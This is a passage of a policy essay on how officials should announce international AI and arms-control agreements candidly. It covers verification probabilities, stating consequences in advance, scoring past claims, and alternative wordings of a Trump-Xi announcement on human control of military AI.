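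Models can also gain abilities without a new training run, for example by doing more computation when answering. Daley therefore describes the agreement as covering a warning sign, not the capability itself. An official could honestly promise a better chance of early warning, but not a cap on how powerful AI becomes. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is more sceptical and argues that arms control's method of counting and capping weapons does not suit a general-purpose technology like AI.

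SIPRI concluded from almost 40 years of arms control that a workable system must detect militarily significant violations early enough for a government to respond. Daley points out that if monitors discover a banned training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, their discovery is informative but too late to be a warning.

"We found no violations" can also mean very different things. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the other country has a secret AI programme, and inspectors would find it within a year 60 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that it exists falls to

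(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9 per cent.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a country is violating an agreement. If inspectors would very probably find a violation, a year in which they find nothing lowers that chance a great deal. If they would find it only 5 per cent of the time, a clean year lowers the chance to 19 per cent. In either case an official could truthfully announce that inspectors had found nothing, but the news would be reassuring only in the first. In The Foreign Service Journal, DeSutter calls inspections with virtually no chance of catching a cheat "feel-good verification", because they can convince people that a threat has gone. A government that reports a clean year should therefore also say how likely its inspectors were to find a violation.

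Better technology would help, but it does not exist yet in the form an agreement would need. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that would let a country prove it ran the right program on the right data without revealing the data. Such a proof covers only the computation a country chooses to show, so inspectors would still need a way to find hidden computers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks building a scalable verification system may take a few years of intense effort. Until then, officials should not announce agreements as if the system were already running.

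No technology can determine how much risk of cheating a government should accept. Daley notes that when Washington and Moscow haggled over the number of test ban inspections in early 1963, neither side's figure came from a scientist. Panda thinks politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology. An official who says "experts have confirmed the treaty is verifiable" is therefore misleadingly presenting a political choice as a scientific finding. He could instead say, "We would probably catch a large violation within a year, and we accept the risk of missing a small one."

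### Say what would count as failure

An announcement should also state what would violate the agreement and how the government would respond. Ifft, who draws lessons from New START and earlier treaties, asks whether the parties can detect a forbidden activity, who decides that it is forbidden and what happens next. Daley wants governments to settle this in advance, with responses that can escalate from small steps, such as extra inspections, to cutting off access to each other's markets.

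Norland could announce that it will treat any warning sent after 48 hours as a breach. It could add that if Sudria turns away Norland's inspectors twice in a row, Norland will stop admitting Sudria's inspectors and tell its own parliament within a month.

A government should announce only the consequences it is willing to carry out. The United States did not act on its 1972 warning about the deadline for a fuller SALT agreement. The 1963 safeguards were easier to keep because they concerned only America's own weapons programme.

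The evidence for this step is mostly theory and practitioners' advice. The step is also risky, because a partner that knows exactly what Norland will tolerate can cheat just below that level. Norland could reduce the risk by reserving the right to respond to smaller breaches.

### Score the claims afterwards

The official's promised report should score each claim as kept, partly kept, broken or unknown. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) is a good starting point. The department uses "violation" only for binding agreements and "adherence" for political commitments. If it has reason to suspect a breach but is not certain, it reports a "concern".

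"Unknown" is the hardest score to publish, because readers may take it as an admission of failure. The IAEA (2026) told Iran in January that without reports and access to the affected facilities, it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. It did not conclude that Iran had diverted any. A government in the same position should report that it does not know, rather than treat a lack of proof as compliance.

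Scoring some earlier claims shows how the method works.

| Claim | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1963: the signatories will stop testing in the air, in space and under water | Kept | Both superpowers moved their tests underground |
| Kennedy, 1963: the treaty "will radically reduce" testing | Unknown | Nobody knows how many tests there would have been without it |
| Kissinger, 1973: a permanent SALT agreement "can and will be negotiated" in 1974 | Broken | The two sides had only an outline by the end of that year |
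| Reagan, 1987: the INF Treaty will eliminate a whole class of missiles | Kept in 1991, broken by 2019 | Both sides destroyed their missiles, but Russia later built a banned one |
| North Korea, 2018: it will "work toward" denuclearization | Broken | The State Department found that it was not adhering to the Singapore statement |
| Altman, 2026: outside evaluators will get employee-like access | Partly kept | Apollo Research could see only selected material and speak freely only with approved employees |
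| Bessent, 2026: humans will always be involved in military decisions that AI makes | Unknown | There is no published text, definition or means of checking |

Every score needs a date, as the INF score shows. It was possible to score the Singapore statement, even though "work toward" could cover almost anything, because the State Department could point to North Korea's continuing nuclear activities and its recent official statements.

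Outside bodies should also score governments' agreements, so that readers can compare their scores with the governments' own. In the same 2025 report, the State Department found that the United States had complied with all its obligations. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence. Governments and agencies have long published compliance findings, but there is hardly any evidence on whether these increase public trust.

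### The costs of candour

The most serious objection to admitting an agreement's weaknesses comes from officials who need votes in a divided legislature, because opponents will quote every weakness the government admits. Daley warns that opponents can treat any imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. They can also raise the standard for verification. According to the Heritage Foundation, the Reagan administration replaced the requirement of "adequate" verification with a stricter test of "effective" verification.

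However, hiding a weakness may not win these opponents over. SIPRI argues that disputes about verification are often really disagreements about military doctrine and whether arms control is a good idea. A senator who dislikes the whole agreement will find something else to object to. Admitting a weakness does not always lose the vote, either. DeSutter notes that the Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention although officials had judged throughout the negotiations that it would be hard to verify. That was an easy case, because the United States had already given up biological weapons on its own. When the vote is close, admitting a weakness might still defeat a treaty.

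Many AI agreements will never face a Senate vote. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, told Shapira that an AI treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* explains that political commitments may not need any Senate action. A president who chooses a political commitment to avoid the Senate can't then claim that he had to exaggerate to win senators' votes.

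When an agreement needs votes, officials should admit each weakness and truthfully answer it in the same sentence. For example, "Inspectors cannot enter military bases, but our satellites would probably spot a large new data centre while it was being built" is harder to quote unfairly than a caveat in a separate paragraph.

A partner may also need to save face. In 1962 John F. Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey to help settle the Cuban missile crisis, and his administration hid the promise from the public. Avoiding a nuclear war was worth some secrecy, but few agreements are that urgent. Usually a government can help its partner by describing both sides' duties in the same terms and leaving out who gave way. A partner that insists on a false claim about inspections is asking for more than help saving face.

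Some evidence has to stay secret because publishing it would reveal how a government spies on others. The State Department puts some of its compliance findings in secret annexes. For AI, Daley suggests that a panel of trusted or security-cleared experts could study the evidence and publish only its conclusions and how uncertain they are. That would not satisfy people who distrust the panel, but it is better than a minister asking the public to believe a claim without explaining it.

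### When a strong claim is justified

Officials can speak boldly about what their own government will do and about what has already happened. "We will publish the inspectors' findings by 1 March, even if they embarrass us" is a strong promise that anyone can check. By 1991, an American president could say without qualification that the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty.

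A strong claim about verification needs more support. DeSutter would call an agreement "effectively verifiable" only if a government can answer yes to three questions:

- Can it and its allies detect cheating better than the other side can hide it?
- Does the agreement meet its needs, given the other side's record and the damage that a violation would do?
- Could it reverse that damage in time?

For most AI agreements that governments could sign today, the answer to at least one of these questions is probably no. In that case, DeSutter advises saying so. A government can still sign an agreement it thinks is worthwhile.

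### The November claim rewritten

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had no published text to quote when he made his claim about the Shenzhen meeting, and news outlets soon made the claim sound firmer. Rediff used the headline "Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations", while Report.az's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026) turned a shared view into a restriction. Officials should therefore assume that most people will read only the first sentence of an announcement, or a headline based on it.

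A sweeping version might be:

> President Trump and President Xi have agreed that machines will never make decisions in war. Humans will always be in control, and the world is safer today.

A cautious version would include the limits:

> President Trump and President Xi agreed in conversation that no major military operation should start without human involvement, but we do not have a written text yet. We still have to define "major" and decide whether a person must approve each strike. Neither country can check what the other's armed forces do. We will try to agree on a text before the leaders meet in Miami next month and will report the result by 31 January, even if we fail.

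This wording assumes that the narrowest of Bessent's three descriptions was accurate and that both governments wanted a text. It uses "involved" because Bessent did and because "approve" would be a stronger claim. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also raised the question about each strike after the interview.

An over-hedged version would protect the speaker from almost any criticism:

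> The leaders discussed a range of matters, which may have included the possible role of human judgement in certain military uses of AI. Any understanding would be non-binding and subject to further consultation.

| Audience | Risk of the sweeping version | Risk of the cautious version | Risk of the over-hedged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | They feel misled when they learn of a weapon that chooses its own targets | They wonder why the leaders did not finish the job | They learn almost nothing |
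| Senators | They ask for the text and find that there isn't one | Opponents quote the line about checking | Supporters see no reason to help |
| Allies | They fear that America has given up automatic missile defences | They worry about what the written text will say | They suspect a secret deal |
| China's government | It denies having agreed to this | It resents a public deadline | It ignores the subject |
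| Experts | They point out the exaggeration at once | They criticise how little the leaders agreed | They conclude that the leaders agreed on nothing |

The cautious version looks best for most of these audiences. Bessent did not need to win a Senate vote, so slightly less enthusiasm would have done him little harm. Some senators might have found the cautious version more useful. According to Frudd, Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced two bills in June that aim to preserve human accountability and judgement as the American military adopts AI. If Kelly knew that the leaders had not defined "major", he could ask the administration how it wanted to define the word.

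An announcement can be cautious without sounding gloomy. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call the 2024 American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons a "valuable first step" and add that much work remains. Bessent could have described Shenzhen in the same way.

The main difficulty is that China, whose own account was vaguer, might have objected to the cautious version too. In that case, Bessent could have reported only what Trump told Xi, which did not require China's permission. If the administration wanted a stronger claim, Trump could have promised that no American commander would launch a major operation without a person's approval. He could have ordered that himself, whatever Xi had agreed to.
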